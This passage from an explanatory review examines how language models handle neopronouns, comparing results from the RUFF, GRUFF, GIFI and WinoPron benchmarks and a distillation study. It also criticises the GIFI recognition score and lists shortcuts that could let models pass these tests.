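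The study covers only *he*, *she* and *they*, so applying it to neopronouns is a guess. A model has no stereotype that links technicians to *smeb*, so stereotypes could only work against the new pronoun. Recency would help until the text used a pronoun for somebody else. After that, the model would depend on binding, which seems to be the weakest of the three mechanisms. A model should therefore handle an invented pronoun well in a text about one person, but a distractor should reduce accuracy more for the invented pronoun than for *he*.

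Mewes and colleagues built GRUFF as a German counterpart to RUFF. German articles and nouns also mark gender, which gives a model extra cues, but the models they tested hardly used a neopronoun until an earlier sentence supplied it. Distractor sentences about another person lowered accuracy for every pronoun. Between 57% and 95% of the errors repeated that person's pronoun, depending on the model and the number of distractors.

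Averaged over texts with and without distractors, the models were right 66.7% of the time with one German neopronoun, *xier*, and 23.5% with the other, *en*, although the text supplied the pronoun in both cases. The difference remained when Mewes and colleagues swapped the gender-neutral nouns that went with each pronoun. They do not explain the difference, but *en* is a very common word in French, Spanish and Dutch and a common ending in German, so its other uses may interfere. A test with *xier* alone would have suggested that models reuse German neopronouns as well as *er* ("he"). This is a further reason to treat carry-over to one pronoun as evidence only about that pronoun.

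### What training in formal reasoning changes

One study does compare models before and after training, though the training was not meant as debiasing. In *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, Gautam (2026) tested six ordinary Qwen and Llama models alongside versions of them that DeepSeek had trained by distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. DeepSeek used about 800,000 outputs of its reasoning model R1, three quarters of them about mathematics, code and logic.

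Accuracy rose on all six pronoun tests in the study, by an average of 31% relative to the original models. Yet Mewes and colleagues summarise the same study as showing that reasoning models barely beat chance when a text involves several people. Both descriptions are accurate, because the 31% figure measures improvement, while the summary describes the level the models reached. For example, on a test with two possible answers, a rise from 40% to 52.4% would be a relative gain of 31%, but the final accuracy would still be just above the 50% expected from guessing.

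The gain may also come less from formal reasoning than the title suggests. Five of the six original models had not been trained to follow instructions, so distillation taught them to answer questions as well as to reason. One of these five, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, improved by 68%. The sixth, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that could already follow instructions, gained much less on coreference and got worse on two of the three pronoun fidelity tests.

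Gautam also compared the distilled Qwen models with versions that had received only instruction training. Distillation helped more on coreference questions, so it probably taught the models something beyond following instructions, but instruction training helped more on pronoun fidelity. These comparisons are imperfect because DeepSeek has not released the data other researchers would need to distil the instruction-trained versions too.

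A general skill could improve a model's performance on a neopronoun such as *xe* without any training on it. The scores can't confirm this, because Gautam reports them by test and not by pronoun, and two of the six tests contain only *he* and *she*. The models' written reasoning suggests what such a skill might look like. One prompt declared Elijah's pronouns as *ae/aer/aer* and left a gap in "Could you lend ___ some money?" The model wrote that it was "not very familiar with these pronouns". It then wrote that *lend* needs an object, compared *him* and *them*, and answered *aer*. The same steps would work for a pronoun that nobody had used before.

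Another model reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning. The prompt gave Keith's pronouns as *co/co/cos/coself*. The model's reasoning treated *co* as meaning a couple of people and used "he" for Keith throughout, but its final answer was *co*. Other outputs treated neopronouns as typing errors. Gautam judged the reasoning plausible in 78% of 116 sampled answers that became correct after distillation, but cautions that reasoning can look plausible without being what the model relied on. The *aer* example is therefore worth investigating but doesn't prove a general skill.

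### What models write instead

When a model fails to use *xe*, it usually substitutes a familiar pronoun, though not always the same one. Hossain and colleagues show how GPT-J, a model from 2021, completed five sentences about Aamari. It replaced *xe* with *he*, *xem* with *her*, *xyr* with *their* and *xyrs* with *his*, and got only *xemself* right. In the RUFF experiments, models given no earlier sentence preferred *he* forms for most gaps. After a distractor sentence about another person, they tended to repeat that person's pronoun. The substitute therefore seems to depend on both the context and a general preference for *he*.

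These substitutions require different fixes in debiasing. A model that falls back on *he* needs to give rare pronouns a higher probability, while one that uses the taxpayer's pronoun needs to keep better track of people, and more training texts with *xe* might not help with that at all. If debiasing with *ze* made a model less likely to default to *he*, its score on *thon* could rise in texts about one person but stay low in texts about two.

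*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* averages seven scores, and one of them measures how consistently a model keeps to the pronoun it was given. Each of the 2,200 prompts for this score uses one pronoun set and ends with "and", so that the model continues the text. A program then works out what share of the pronouns in the continuation belong to that set. The recognition score combines these accuracies for the eleven sets into a single number:

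recognition score = 1 ÷ (1 + standard deviation of the accuracies ÷ average accuracy)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is supposed to be better, but it is high whenever the accuracies are equal, even if they are all low. A model that kept to the right pronoun 10% of the time for every set would score a perfect 1, because its standard deviation would be zero. A model with 95% accuracy for *he*, *she* and *they* and 50% for each of the eight neopronouns would score only about 0.76, although it is better with every pronoun. A researcher who compared scores before and after debiasing could mistake a drop in accuracy on *he* for an improvement on *xe*, so the separate accuracies for each pronoun are much more useful.

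### What a high score on an invented pronoun would mean

None of these studies used a pronoun set that the researchers had invented. Adding one would be easy in every case, since all of them fill templates or replace pronouns by program. It would rule out earlier exposure as the explanation for a high score, but it would not rule out the shortcuts:

| Task | What the model gets | Shortcut that works even for *smeb* |
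|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap after a declaration | All five forms | Pick a form by its place in the list |
| Choosing a person's likely gender | The pronoun in one sentence | Answer "non-binary" unless *he* or *she* appears |
| SlayQA | The pronoun in the text and some answers | Ignore pronouns and pick the most plausible answer |
| RUFF without distractors | The exact form, used once | Repeat the latest pronoun |
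| RUFF with distractors | The exact form, then another person's pronoun | Repeat the first pronoun |
| Continuing a GIFI prompt | Some forms in use | Repeat a pronoun from the prompt |

Some of these shortcuts are fine in a chatbot. If a user declares *smeb* and the model picks the right form from the list, it hardly matters how it did so. It is harder for a chatbot to keep using *smeb* for the right person over a long conversation about several people.

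A coreference system, by contrast, has to recognise *smeb* in a text that introduces it without comment. WinoPron tests this better than any task in the table, because each sentence contains the pronoun only once and the answer is one of two people, so a model can't succeed by copying a pronoun. The instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 models showed no large gap between *he* and *xe* on WinoPron, which is the most encouraging evidence so far that a general language model can resolve a rare pronoun without special training. It is unknown whether they would do as well with *smeb*.

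All these neopronoun scores also come from models that are old by the standards of December 2026. The newest models date from 2025, and several of the studies used models from 2023 or 2024, so the low scores don't show how well the best current models can handle *xe*. Stronger models may well make fewer mistakes with distractors too, but higher scores on the published sets would not answer the question about new pronouns, because each new model has had more opportunity to read about *xe* and *thon*.
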